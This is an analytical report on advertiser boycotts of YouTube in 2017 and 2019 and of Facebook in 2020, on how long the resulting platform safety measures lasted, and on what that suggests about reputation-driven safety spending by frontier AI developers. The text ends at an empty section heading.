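# Advertiser boycotts and platform safety spending as a precedent for AI developers

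## Why a company might pay for safety to protect its reputation

Most large social media platforms are free to use and earn their money from advertising, which gives advertisers leverage over them. Many large brands stopped advertising on YouTube in 2017 and on Facebook in 2020 because of what users were posting there. Social media companies expanded their safety work after those boycotts, but many cut it back after 2022. This may be a precedent for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also do safety work that no law requires, partly because customers, advertisers or the public might otherwise turn away. The question is how long this reputation-driven safety spending will last.

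Answering that question requires separating whether the company lost advertising revenue, whether it responded, and whether the response lasted. A company can respond to a boycott that cost it almost nothing, and can drop the response a few years later.

### What advertisers buy and what they fear

An advertising-funded platform shows people posts and videos, places advertisements among them, and charges advertisers for views or clicks, usually at a price set by an automated auction. It can sell more advertisements when it has more users or when each user spends more time on it.

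Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff, rules and tools a platform uses to limit illegal, cruel or fraudulent posts. Policy staff write the rules, software flags likely violations, and human reviewers decide the harder cases, remove posts, suspend accounts and hear appeals. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's spending on content moderation at $3.7 billion, or 5% of revenue, which was more than Twitter's entire annual revenue (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, 2022).

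An advertiser usually doesn't choose which post its advertisement appears beside. If a car maker's advertisement runs before an extremist's video, a journalist can take a screenshot and report that the car maker pays for extremism. Sometimes that is true, because YouTube gives part of the advertising money to whoever made the video. Brand safety is an advertiser's effort to keep its advertisements away from content that could harm its reputation.

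Studies disagree about how much harm a bad placement does. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Bellman and colleagues, which found that advertisements shown before unsafe YouTube videos lost none of their effectiveness, and two later papers that did find damage. Advertisers nonetheless act as if the damage is real. Smith and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 200 decision-makers at companies that spend over $10 million a year on advertising. More than 80% worried about brand safety. They said they would pay nearly 50% extra for a guarantee of safe placement, though the true figure is probably lower because their answers didn't commit them to paying.

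Only some advertisers have a reputation to protect in this way. A brand advertiser, such as a soap company or a bank, pays so that people will know and like it. The benefit arrives slowly and is hard to measure, so the company can pause its advertising for a month without seeing much change in sales. A small shop that sells phone cases online pays for clicks that lead to orders. It can count those orders the next morning and loses them as soon as it stops advertising, and no journalist will ask why its advertisement ran beside a vile post. The distinction isn't strict, since big companies buy advertising for direct sales too. Still, a platform that earns most of its money from millions of small shops has less to fear from advertiser withdrawal (advertisers pausing or ending their spending) than a platform with high revenue concentration, where a few large customers supply much of the income.

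### When safety spending pays

The incentive fits in one line. Reputation-driven safety spending pays when

*fall in the chance of a scandal × revenue that would leave × how long it stays away > cost of the safety work*

where a scandal is an episode bad enough to make advertisers leave.

Suppose a platform without a safety programme faces a 30% chance of a scandal in any year, and a programme costing $100 million a year would lower that chance to 10%. A scandal would cost the platform $900 million, because advertisers who spend $150 million a month would stay away for six months. Lowering the chance by 20 percentage points would then be worth 0.20 × $900 million, or $180 million a year, which is $80 million more than the programme costs. The programme would break even if the advertisers stayed away for a little over three months, and would lose money if they returned sooner.

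| Invented case | Fall in yearly chance | Revenue that leaves, per month | Months away | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme pays | 20 points | $150m | 6 | $180m | $100m |
| Little revenue leaves | 20 points | $40m | 6 | $48m | $100m |
| Revenue returns quickly | 20 points | $150m | 2 | $60m | $100m |
| A cheaper measure comes first | 5 points | $150m | 6 | $45m | $100m |

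A platform loses little revenue when most of its advertisers are small, or when the large ones complain in public but keep buying. Lost revenue returns quickly when advertisers need the audience more than they mind the content. In the last row, if the platform can spend $20 million on a tool that keeps advertisements away from ugly content, and the tool alone cuts the chance of a scandal from 30% to 15%, it saves $135 million, a far better bargain than the programme. Adding the programme would then cut the chance from 15% to 10%, which is worth $45 million but still costs $100 million, so a profit-seeking company would buy only the tool.

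The condition is crude because it uses revenue rather than profit. A platform can also lose users, recruits and the patience of regulators in a scandal, which are reasons to spend more. The bigger difficulty is that nobody inside the company knows the first term. Just after a scandal, executives will put the chance of another one high. After three years without one they may put it low, even if the programme is the reason there wasn't one. The real risk hasn't changed, but the estimated saving has shrunk, so the programme now looks easy to cut.

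### The cheaper measure

Placement controls keep advertisements away from certain content without removing that content. Smith and colleagues describe how they work on news sites, where specialist firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science use software to analyse a page's text and assign the page a risk level in categories such as violence, drugs or adult content. When the page's advertising space goes to auction, the system that bids for the advertiser checks those ratings against the advertiser's requirements and doesn't bid if the page fails. Demonetisation is harsher because it removes all advertisements, and the income they bring, from a video or channel, but the content stays online.

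The ratings are unreliable. Smith and colleagues collected them for 4,352 articles on 51 news domains. When two firms had rated the same article, they disagreed about its safety 23% of the time, and when three had, they disagreed 42% of the time. DoubleVerify rated one Forbes article about crime safe, while the other two firms rated it unsafe. These were news stories rather than users' posts, so the figures don't indicate the error rate on a social platform. They do show that advertisers will rely on a control that works badly. That reliance has limits, since the large brands left YouTube in 2017 even though it already had keyword-based controls.

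When placement controls work well, they keep ads away from harmful content but leave users as exposed to it as before, and the platform loses a commercial reason to deal with that content.

### What economic models find

Economists have used formal models to work out how much a profit-seeking platform would moderate. Liu and colleagues model the incentive that comes from users. They place users evenly along a line from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). A user at point *x* gains α*x* from posting, so more extreme users enjoy posting more. Each user also gains *v* from reading, less a penalty for every post more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cut-off and deletes everything above it, which drives out extreme users and draws in milder ones who now find reading tolerable. It earns either a fixed sum per user from advertisers or a subscription fee that it sets.

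An advertising-funded platform in this model moderates only if α is below √(2*v*), that is, if people care enough about reading compared with posting, and its cut-off is then √(2*v*). A subscription platform moderates in fewer circumstances, but when it does, its cut-off is stricter, at √(2*v*/3). For example, with invented values of *v* = 0.18 and α = 0.2, the advertising platform deletes the most extreme 40% of content and keeps 60% of potential users, compared with about 38% if it deleted nothing. The subscription platform deletes the most extreme 65%. The difference arises because the fee screens out mild users, so a subscription platform that doesn't moderate keeps users who don't much mind extreme content. If it decides to attract mild users, it can delete extreme content and lower the fee together, which an advertising platform can't do because it charges no fee.

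As a rough check on their argument, Liu and colleagues collected the written policies of 103 platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both earned most of their revenue from subscriptions. Among the platforms that did moderate, those funded by advertising tended to have looser policies. This pattern fits the argument, though a written policy is weak evidence of what a platform enforces. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021), gives Parler as an example of a site with little moderation whose users care more about posting, and YouTube as one whose users care more about watching.

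If this is right, a platform has a reason to moderate even when no advertiser has ever complained, and that part of its safety work should continue after any boycott ends. However, Liu and colleagues also find that an advertising platform may not gain from more accurate moderation software, because a less accurate filter lets some extreme users stay, and they also count towards the audience.

The paper's model leaves out the possibility that advertisers withdraw. It assumes that the market fixes the revenue per user. According to the paper, the results still hold if that revenue falls as content grows more extreme, provided the effect is small, but the effect may be large when advertisers withdraw.

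In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2025) model a single platform that chooses a price for advertisements and the share of unsafe content to remove. Each extra bit of removal costs more than the last. Users dislike advertisements, but may dislike or enjoy unsafe content. Advertisers earn *r* for each user they reach and lose λ, their brand risk, for each unit of unsafe content left on the platform.

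In this model, stricter moderation makes an advertiser's surroundings safer and changes the size of the audience. If users dislike unsafe content, both effects favour moderation. If they enjoy it, moderation shrinks the audience, and the platform removes nothing when λ is no greater than φ*r*, where φ is the pleasure a user takes in unsafe content. In that case, the value to advertisers of the audience that unsafe content attracts at least offsets their embarrassment.

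When moderation is expensive, a platform moderates more as brand risk rises, but only up to a point, after which it moderates less. With the values Madio and Quinn use to illustrate this (a moderation cost of 0.5 and users who mildly enjoy unsafe content), their formula implies that the platform removes about 7% of unsafe content when λ is 0.2, 13% when it is 0.5, and only 5% when it is 0.8. The price of an advertisement drops throughout, from 0.33 to 0.05. Winning back very nervous advertisers would take more moderation than the platform can afford, so instead of moderating more, it offers a discount to advertisers who have no better option. When moderation is cheap, it rises with brand risk.

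Madio and Quinn also find that a platform can moderate too much from society's point of view when advertisers are very sensitive and users hardly care. After advertisers abandoned Bill O'Reilly's programme on Fox News, Politico's Jack Shafer raised a similar worry, that media firms tired of such reactions might become wary of airing controversial voices, which would give advertisers an implicit veto (Fortune, 2017). A legal floor, by contrast, is the safety work a company must do by law whatever its customers want. When the law demands more moderation than the platform would choose, the platform raises its advertising price and still attracts more advertisers, but its profit is no higher and usually lower, so it has no reason to keep up the extra work if the law is repealed.

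Both models describe a choice that a platform makes once. They don't include advertisers who leave and return a few months later, so they provide no information about the third term in the break-even condition, which is how long advertisers withhold their spending.

### Which boycotted companies give in

Evidence on real boycotts comes largely from Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined American corporate boycotts reported in major national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media attention, and this attention had a larger effect if the company's reputation had already declined. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference, according to a summary from Northwestern's Kellogg School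 in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

The sources differ on how many companies gave in. NewsOne's summary gives 53 of 144, or 37%. Scholars Strategy Network's profile page, *Brayden King*, gives 25% for the same paper, and *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) puts past estimates at "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts. A fair reading is that between a quarter and a little over a third of companies gave in. The rate for all boycotts is almost certainly lower, because these samples include only boycotts that a national newspaper covered.

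King's 2011 paper tests how 133 boycotts with 189 corporate targets affected share prices. King compared each company's two-day return with the return predicted from its past performance and the wider market. The average target lost half a percent when activists announced the boycott, and about 0.7% for each day of national coverage afterwards, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage but did not affect the first drop. Companies near the top of Fortune magazine's ranking of admired firms attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King advised them to concede early.

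Lost sales are only a small part of the reason a company might pay for safety. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, published in 2017, and he suggested that companies might do better to wait, since public attention now moves on so fast. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, reached a similar view from data on store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. The Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that consumer campaigns rarely worked, and that investors, suppliers and regulators may have much more power to change a company.

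Companies can also respond to a boycott by publicizing their good works, which costs less than any concession. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about charity, the environment and other good works from 221 boycotted companies. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after it, while the number of other press releases did not rise. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott.

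Most of this research is about shoppers rather than advertisers. A few hundred advertisers can account for a lot of revenue, and each can stop spending with one instruction to its media agency, so lost revenue may matter more than it did in King's samples. But brand advertisers leave mainly to protect their own reputations, so press coverage puts pressure on them as well as on the platform. When the coverage stops, advertisers probably have less reason to stay away, and the platform has less reason to keep paying for safety. King also studied whether companies concede, not whether they keep their word afterwards.

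### What it means for a response to last

Durability is how much of a safety measure remains after the pressure that produced it has passed. There are four ways to measure it, and they can give different results.

Staff means the employees and contractors who do trust and safety work. Cutting them saves money at once, so a retreat often shows first in headcount, but a smaller team can also mean that software has taken over some of the reviewing. Rules are the written policies. Leaving a rule on a website costs nothing, so its presence proves little unless somebody still enforces it. Tools include detection software, systems for reporting abuse, and placement controls. They tend to be expensive to build and cheap to run, which makes platforms more likely to keep them, although detection software gets worse if nobody updates it as abusers change their methods. Results are how much harmful content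 users see and how often. They matter most but are the hardest to check from outside, because the platform holds the data and can change how it counts.

The break-even condition suggests the order in which a company would cut its safety spending. Placement controls should last longest, because advertisers still want them after press coverage fades. Reviewers who handle harms that advertisers never see and most users never encounter are most at risk of being cut.

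## The 2017 advertiser withdrawal from YouTube

In 2017, about 250 advertisers cut or paused their spending on YouTube, or threatened to. Google responded with nearly every kind of safety measure available to a platform. Some of these removed harmful videos, while others only kept advertisements away from them, so the episode is an early test of which kind lasts.

### How a Mercedes advertisement reached an Isis video

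On 9 February 2017 The Times (2017), a British newspaper, reported that a Mercedes advertisement had appeared on a YouTube video that showed the Isis flag and played a song praising jihad. Its journalists found advertisements for hundreds of other brands on extremist videos and websites. An advertisement for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, ran on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group.

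Mercedes hadn't chosen to advertise on that video. In automated, or programmatic, advertising, advertisers mostly pay to reach a kind of person, wherever that person is online. When someone opens a web page, their internet address and browsing history go to an auction site such as Google's DoubleClick Ad Exchange. Advertisers' agencies bid almost instantly to show that person an advertisement, and a car maker's agency will bid more for someone who has visited car sites. The winning advertisement appears on the page, and the page's owner can receive a share of the money. Someone who visits the Mercedes website may therefore see a Mercedes advertisement on a hate site two months later.

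Advertisers tried to prevent this with blacklists of terms and sites, but these blocked only what someone had thought to list. Keyword matching could even cause the problem. Two years earlier, another newspaper investigation had found an advertisement for Royal Ascot, a horse-racing event, on a site about sex with animals, apparently because the word "horse" appeared there so often.

People who posted videos on YouTube received 55% of the advertising revenue, and Google kept 45%. They needed Google's approval before they could earn anything, and supporters of extremism appeared to have obtained it. Advertising agencies also had a financial incentive not to scrutinise programmatic advertising. Industry sources told The Times that many agencies added undisclosed mark-ups to it and so gained by steering clients towards it. The six largest agencies denied any wrongdoing.

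### The withdrawal

Jaguar Land Rover stopped all its digital advertising in Britain the day after the report, and Sandals and Marie Curie cut some of theirs, according to Marketing Week's *Should brands be pulling digital ad spend over ‘funding terror’ claims?* (2017). A larger round of withdrawals came in mid-March, when The Times reported that public-sector advertisements were running beside homophobic and antisemitic videos. Fortune (2017) reported that on 17 March the British government suspended its YouTube advertising and Google attended a meeting at the Cabinet Office. Sainsbury's, Argos and the Guardian had also withdrawn.

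By 20 March, Marks & Spencer, HSBC, McDonald's and the BBC had pulled their advertising too. That day Matt Brittin, Google's head of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, apologised to advertisers at a conference in London. Google had a lot to lose in Britain, where its 2016 revenue was $7.8 billion, nearly 9% of its global total, according to Reuters' *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017).

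The next day Google promised stricter rules and better controls, but the withdrawal spread. By 23 March AT&T, Starbucks and Pepsi had joined, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. Liedtke (2017), in *YouTube ad boycott could spell trouble for Alphabet's Google*, put the peak number of advertisers at about 250.

The count of 250 companies overstates the withdrawal. General Motors kept advertising on YouTube's home page. Walmart and Johnson & Johnson, which Liedtke lists among the boycotters, said they would keep buying space on a premium selection of popular channels. *The algorithmic dance* (Kumar, 2019), published in *Internet Policy Review*, describes the 250 as companies that had threatened or announced a pause.

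Some of Google's critics also stood to gain. AT&T and Verizon were building advertising networks to compete with Google, and the newspapers behind the story competed with it for advertising. *A timeline of the YouTube brand safety debacle* (Manafy, 2017) lists a Financial Times headline from 26 March about advertisers seeking discounts. These interests may help to explain why the story stayed in the news for weeks, though they don't make the placements less embarrassing.

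### What it cost Google

Nomura Instinet, a brokerage, estimated YouTube's revenue for the year at $10.2 billion and said it could lose up to 7.5% of that, or about $750 million. *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (Ingram, 2017) reports that RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, expected the effect to be minimal. A month later, RBC analyst Mark Mahaney estimated that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would lose between $300 million and $1.5 billion in net revenue, counting Google's video advertising on other websites as well as YouTube.

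Alphabet (2018) reported revenue of $110.9 billion for 2017, up 23%. RBC's highest predicted loss was less than 2% of that. Revenue grew by about $20 billion during the year, so a loss of the predicted size could have occurred without showing in the total.

YouTube's loss can't be calculated from Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet first published YouTube's advertising revenue in February 2020, reporting $8.15 billion for 2017, $11.16 billion for 2018 and $15.15 billion for 2019 (Alphabet, 2020). It gave no figure for 2016, so YouTube's growth in the year of the withdrawal can't be calculated either. The 2017 figure is about $2 billion below Nomura's forecast, but that gap is nearly three times the loss Nomura predicted, and Nomura was estimating revenue that Alphabet kept secret, so most of the gap probably reflects an error in the forecast. Even a figure for 2016 would not show what YouTube would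 have earned in 2017 if the advertisers had stayed.

Any damage was temporary, since YouTube's advertising revenue rose by 37% in 2018, but some companies stayed away for a long time. AT&T, Verizon and FX Networks had still not returned at the end of April 2017, and the MarketWatch headline on Manafy's list reporting that the boycott appeared to be over did not come until October 2018.

If so little money left, the size of Google's response needs explaining. Kumar takes it as a sign that YouTube thought its survival was gravely threatened. A more modest explanation is that Google was protecting future income. The story broke just before the season when American television networks sign long-term contracts with big brands, and YouTube wanted some of those budgets. Politicians were also pressing Google. On 1 May 2017, a committee of British MPs called social media companies "shamefully far"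 from dealing with illegal and dangerous content and urged the government to consult on fines (Wilkins, 2017, *Parliamentary Home Affairs Committee report on abuse, hate, and extremism online*). The MPs' influence on Google can't be cleanly separated from the advertisers'.

### What Google changed

Google began with placement controls, which it could introduce quickly. In March it announced default settings that excluded potentially objectionable content, and let advertisers keep their ads off particular channels across their whole account. It later offered five categories that advertisers could exclude, including "Tragedy and conflict" and "Sensitive social issues". According to Kumar, the latter covered news commentary and documentaries about war. Advertisers who didn't want to choose individual categories could pick one of three broad tiers of content, and Google recommended the middle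 one.

These controls only changed where advertisements ran, and a news channel that reported on extremists could lose income because advertisers had excluded its whole category. Creators, the people who make and post videos, bore much of the cost. Google bore some by refunding advertisers for some advertisements that had already run.

YouTube was already demonetising videos before the scandal. According to Social Media Today, it had broadened its criteria in 2015 without telling creators. Creators again bore the cost of the stricter guidelines YouTube applied after March 2017, which listed nine types of content as unsuitable for most advertisers. One type, "Controversial issues and sensitive events", covered war, terrorism and sexual abuse even if a video showed nothing graphic, and could include news reports.

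In June 2017 Google restricted videos that contained inflammatory religious or supremacist material but broke no rule. It put them behind a warning and disabled advertising, comments and endorsements. This protected users more than ordinary demonetisation did, because it made the videos harder to come across, though anyone who wanted to watch one still could.

Outside verification let advertisers check where their advertisements had run without relying on Google. In February 2017, before the withdrawal, YouTube had begun an audit of the data used by three measurement firms, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Moat. After the withdrawal it also promised reports on brand safety, but in January 2018 Google was still testing them with Integral Ad Science and hoped to start a trial with DoubleVerify soon (Google, 2018). Verification does not remove content, and advertisers usually pay the measurement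 firms for it.

Google paid for the work that did remove content, which combined software with human reviewers. From June 2017 YouTube used machine learning to flag violent extremist videos. By December it had removed more than 150,000 of them, 98% of which the software had flagged, according to YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*. Staff had reviewed nearly two million videos by hand, partly to train the software. These figures don't measure how much YouTube missed or how many people had watched the videos before they were removed.

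In the same post, Wojcicki made the best-known promise of the period, to bring the number of people "across Google" who dealt with content that might violate its policies to more than 10,000 in 2018. Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017) reported a plan to hire at least 10,000 reviewers, but the figure was a total that included existing staff. Wojcicki didn't say how many people already did the work or how many would transfer from other jobs, as Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out, so the promise could have meant thousands of new reviewers or far fewer.

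The timing suggests that advertisers influenced Wojcicki's pledge. In late November, a British newspaper found big brands' advertisements on innocent videos of children that had attracted seemingly paedophilic comments. Some companies halted their YouTube advertising, according to AFP's *10,000 Google staff set to police YouTube content* (2017). Wojcicki made the pledge about a week later.

The last big change restricted which channels could earn money. In April 2017, YouTube had stopped running advertisements on a partner channel's videos until the channel reached 10,000 lifetime views (YouTube 2017). In January 2018, it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous 12 months, and from 20 February it applied this to existing channels too. With fewer channels to check, Google could check each one more carefully.

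The new thresholds removed no videos and cost Google little. Google told advertisers that the remaining channels accounted for more than 95% of their reach on YouTube. Small creators lost income, though most lost little. According to YouTube (2018), 99% of the channels that lost their income had earned less than $100 in the preceding year. Future creators probably lost more, because they would have to build an audience without pay. In a letter to creators that spring, YouTube (2018) acknowledged their frustration but said the change had "strengthened advertiser confidence".

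### What demonetisation did to creators

Kumar studied the effects by tracing YouTube's policy changes and collecting creators' accounts of them from public posts and interviews. The study has no random sample, so it shows how the system could go wrong but not how often.

One of the creators, Nick Schade, made videos about building kayaks from thin strips of wood. For months, the software flagged his videos whenever "strip" appeared in the title, and human reviewers reversed the decision each time. The makers of a crochet channel uploaded two versions of a tutorial to find out what was wrong with it, and concluded that the problem was the phrase "was just bugging me". David Pakman, who ran a political show with more than half a million subscribers, worded his titles and descriptions more carefully to avoid being flagged.

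Appeals were easier for established channels. A demonetised video needed 1,000 views within a week to qualify for human review, unless its channel had more than 10,000 subscribers. But some creators gained from the new system. Jörg Sprave, who ran a channel about slingshots and gave up full-time YouTube work in July 2018, told Kumar that channels with recipes or songs for babies were earning many times what they had before.

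Kumar also argues that YouTube showed demonetised videos to fewer people. Sprave's viewing figures fell when YouTube demonetised his videos and recovered when it reversed the decision. YouTube replied that its recommendation system had no information about which videos carried advertisements, but that the reason for restricting advertisements on a video could also affect its recommendations. Kumar finds the match in timing too close for that explanation, but a single rating used for both advertising and recommendations would change both at once.

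Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022) audited the system on a much larger scale in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*. They followed 354,884 new videos from 9,695 channels between 22 July and 9 September 2020, and deliberately included channels that users had linked to in political or banned forums on Reddit. To infer whether a video was earning money, they checked the code of its page for advertising instructions at least once every two hours.

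Only about 0.5% of the videos lost their advertisements after publication. Of these, more than a quarter got them back, which suggests that the software made a lot of mistakes. Channel size mattered:

| Subscribers | Videos that lost advertisements | Share of those later restored | Median time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
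| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

The 0.5% figure understates how often the software refused advertising, because the audit couldn't see decisions made before publication. Creators could upload a video privately, wait up to an hour for the software's decision, and edit the video if it was refused advertising. Another 11% of the videos never carried advertisements, and Dunna and colleagues couldn't tell whether the software or the creator had decided that. The pandemic had also left YouTube short of human reviewers, so the figures may not represent a normal year.

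The audit gives some support to the claim about lost viewers. In the week after a video lost its advertisements, its channel's view growth was 11.8 percentage points lower than that of comparison channels (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 21.5). The effect was about 30 points for channels with 100,000 to a million subscribers, but it wasn't statistically significant for smaller or larger ones. The estimate is based on 226 demonetised videos, and whatever made the software reject a video may also have put viewers off.

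Creators had suspected that YouTube kept a list of banned words. Dunna and colleagues found no word in a title that always led to demonetisation, although "spiderman" did so 30% of the time. Videos about Black Lives Matter or gay and transgender issues lost advertising at about the average rate but were less likely to get it back. Videos about Islam lost advertising at a rate of 4.2%, more than eight times the average, and YouTube restored it to fewer than 2% of those. The researchers watched a selection and couldn't see why. Google had tightened the system after a scandal about jihadist videos, so it might well have misjudged ordinary religious ones, but the audit can't establish that this happened.

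### The 2019 withdrawal

In February 2019 Nestlé and Disney suspended their YouTube advertising after newspapers reported that paedophiles were exploiting videos carrying the companies' advertisements and using the comments sections, according to a press summary by the Home Office (2019), Britain's interior ministry. A very similar problem had preceded the reviewer pledge 15 months earlier.

Most of the 2017 measures couldn't have caught the abuse in the comments. Placement controls and demonetisation rules were based on the video itself, and a cautious advertiser is happy to appear beside a video of children playing. The income thresholds didn't help, since a popular family channel passes them easily. Only the reviewers and the comment moderation were aimed at this harm. In December 2017 Wojcicki had written that YouTube was closing hundreds of thousands of comments, and that its commitment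 would be "sustained and unwavering". YouTube's efforts may have reduced the abuse, but enough remained for newspapers to report it.

The second withdrawal had no visible effect on YouTube's advertising revenue, which grew by 36% in 2019. Advertisers kept looking for other ways to put pressure on platforms, including an industry standards body founded later that year.

### What was still in place by 2021

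The measures that governed advertising had mostly survived. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022), a study of how conspiracy videos make money, lists the same income thresholds that YouTube had set in 2018, along with automatic and manual checks for content unfit for advertisers. The thresholds remained even after YouTube later loosened its content rules. In August 2026 YouTube announced what it called the first significant changes to the programme since 2018, which make it harder to join. From February 2027 new applicants will need 8,000 hours of viewing, twice the old requirement, or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days. Advertisers also still had placement controls. Dunna and colleagues cite a later study by Yin and Sankin, which found signs that YouTube used blocklists to keep advertisements off problematic videos.

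Google had presented the 2018 thresholds as a way to decide which channels had earned the right to run advertisements. In November 2020 it began to allow advertisements on videos whose creators weren't in the partner programme, and it could keep all of the revenue. This changed one part of the 2018 bargain in Google's favour, because a channel too small for the programme could now carry advertisements without its creator being paid. YouTube could still withhold advertising from a video that broke its guidelines.

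What happened to the reviewers is much less clear. YouTube relied more heavily on software in 2020 because the pandemic kept reviewers from working, so the change doesn't show that Google had lost interest. The pledge covered only 2018. It counted people in unspecified roles across all of Google and gave no starting number, so outsiders had no baseline for measuring a later cut.

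## The 2020 Stop Hate for Profit boycott of Facebook

In 2020, civil rights groups organized a one-month advertiser boycott of Facebook with a list of demands. They planned it in advance, whereas the brands that left YouTube in 2017 were reacting to newspaper reports about their own advertisements. More than 1,000 companies joined the Facebook boycott. Facebook's revenue kept growing, but the company made several of the changes the groups wanted. It was also under pressure from several other sources at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the boycott achieved.

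### The organisers and their demands

On 17 June 2020, six organisations asked large companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. Common Sense Media (2020), one of the six, listed the others as the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism; the civil rights groups NAACP and Color of Change; the media reform group Free Press; and Sleeping Giants, whose activists had already persuaded companies to stop advertising on the right-wing site Breitbart.

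Three weeks earlier, police in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests were under way across the United States. According to *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), the organisers chose Facebook partly because it had treated President Trump's inflammatory posts more leniently than other platforms had.

Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* lists ten demands, including a senior executive for civil rights, independent audits, the removal of extremist groups and live help for people facing severe harassment. Only the demand for refunds on advertisements shown beside content that Facebook later removed concerns advertisers' money.

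### Who stopped advertising

More than 1,100 companies had joined by the end of July, or roughly one in 8,000 of Facebook's more than 9 million active advertisers (Rev, *Facebook FB Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2020). That ratio understates the boycott's scale, because 90 of Facebook's top 500 advertisers took part, according to a count by Colin Sebastian, an analyst at the investment bank Baird (Abril, *These big companies have cut the most daily ad dollars*, 2020).

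Nine of the 100 biggest spenders publicly announced a pause, and their combined spending fell from $26.2 million to $507,500 for 1 to 29 July, according to estimates from the data firm Pathmatics in The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (2020). Other companies' spending did not always reflect whether they had joined the boycott. Abril found that some Unilever brands kept buying advertisements after Unilever had joined, while Samsung, Geico and Walmart made large cuts without joining.

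### Why revenue barely moved

Those nine companies withheld $25.7 million, about 0.1% of Facebook's revenue for the quarter. Sebastian put the total loss for July at $200 million, or 1% of quarterly revenue.

Facebook (2020) reported that its advertising revenue grew by about 10% year over year in the first three weeks of July, the same rate as in the second quarter. July may still have been a slowdown. Revenue had been flat in early April and recovered strongly in May and June, so it was probably growing faster than 10% by the end of June. Facebook listed the boycott among four reasons for expecting growth to stay near 10%.

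Growth rose after July. Facebook (2020) reported third-quarter total revenue of $21.47 billion and advertising revenue of $21.2 billion, both up 22%. If July's growth was 10% for the whole month, August and September must have averaged about 28%. If the boycott caused the entire gap between those rates, it would have cost Facebook about $1 billion, or 5% of the quarter's advertising revenue. That figure is a rough ceiling and far too high as an estimate, because Facebook attributed most of the later growth to shops moving online during the pandemic. A $200 million loss, Sebastian's figure, would have taken about 3.5 percentage points off July's growth, which is believable.

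Facebook's loss was small because of the kind of advertising it sold. Its finance chief, Dave Wehner, told analysts in the *Second Quarter 2020 Follow Up Call* (2020) that the vast majority was direct response, meaning ads designed to produce an immediate sale or click. Small online sellers couldn't easily give these up in a recession. MarTech's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* reports that average daily spending by the roughly 20,000 advertisers using Madgicx's advertising software rose slightly between June and July, from $3.78 million to $3.83 million.

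Facebook's ad auction probably also limited the revenue it lost in July, because when a large bidder leaves, the price of ad space falls and another advertiser buys it. Wehner described this happening at the start of the pandemic, when game companies with standing low bids cheaply bought space that others no longer wanted. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect in July.

### Two figures for the top 100 advertisers

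Press reports during the boycott gave two very different figures for how much of Facebook's advertising revenue came from its largest advertisers. One was 6% from the top 100 brands, and the other was 16% from the top 100 advertisers.

The 6% figure comes from Pathmatics and covers all of 2019, when the 100 highest-spending brands accounted for $4.2 billion, according to a CNN article quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. The 16% figure covers the second quarter of 2020 and comes from Wehner, who had access to Facebook's own accounts.

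The difference in dates can't explain the gap, because Wehner said the share had fallen over the past year, so it was above 16% in the second quarter of 2019. More likely, Pathmatics saw only part of the spending. MediaPost's *Facebook Digital Ads One Year After A Public Break* gives Pathmatics' total for all Facebook advertising as $12.9 billion in the year before the boycott, while the 6% figure implies that Facebook earned about $70 billion in 2019. Pathmatics' figures for individual companies cover American advertisements, so the 6% probably compares American spending with worldwide revenue. Pathmatics may also have counted a company's brands separately.

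Wehner's 16% is the better figure, but it overstates how exposed Facebook was to this boycott. He said that fewer than half of Facebook's top 100 advertisers would appear on a list such as Ad Age's 100 largest advertisers. Many of the rest were presumably companies with little public reputation to defend.

### The pandemic and Twitter's June

The pandemic reduced Facebook's revenue by cutting many large companies' marketing budgets, but also increased it by sending small sellers online. Some of the large companies may have found it convenient to present a saving as a protest. Eleven of the 20 largest advertisers that paused had already halved their combined American spending on Facebook before the pandemic, from $825.8 million in 2018 to $417 million in 2019, according to Digiday's *Advertisers were cutting their Facebook ad spending well before the boycott began*.

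Twitter's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Its advertising revenue was 15% lower in the last three weeks of June than a year earlier, and eMarketer's *Facebook ad boycott did not affect the social network's ad revenues* (2020) attributes the fall to the boycott. Twitter (2020) instead blamed brands that had paused advertising during the protests, and said demand improved once they returned. The fall was also smaller than the 23% fall for the full quarter. Because the effects of the protests, the pandemic and the boycott can't be separated, the 15% fall is weak evidence that the boycott hurt Twitter.

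### What Facebook conceded

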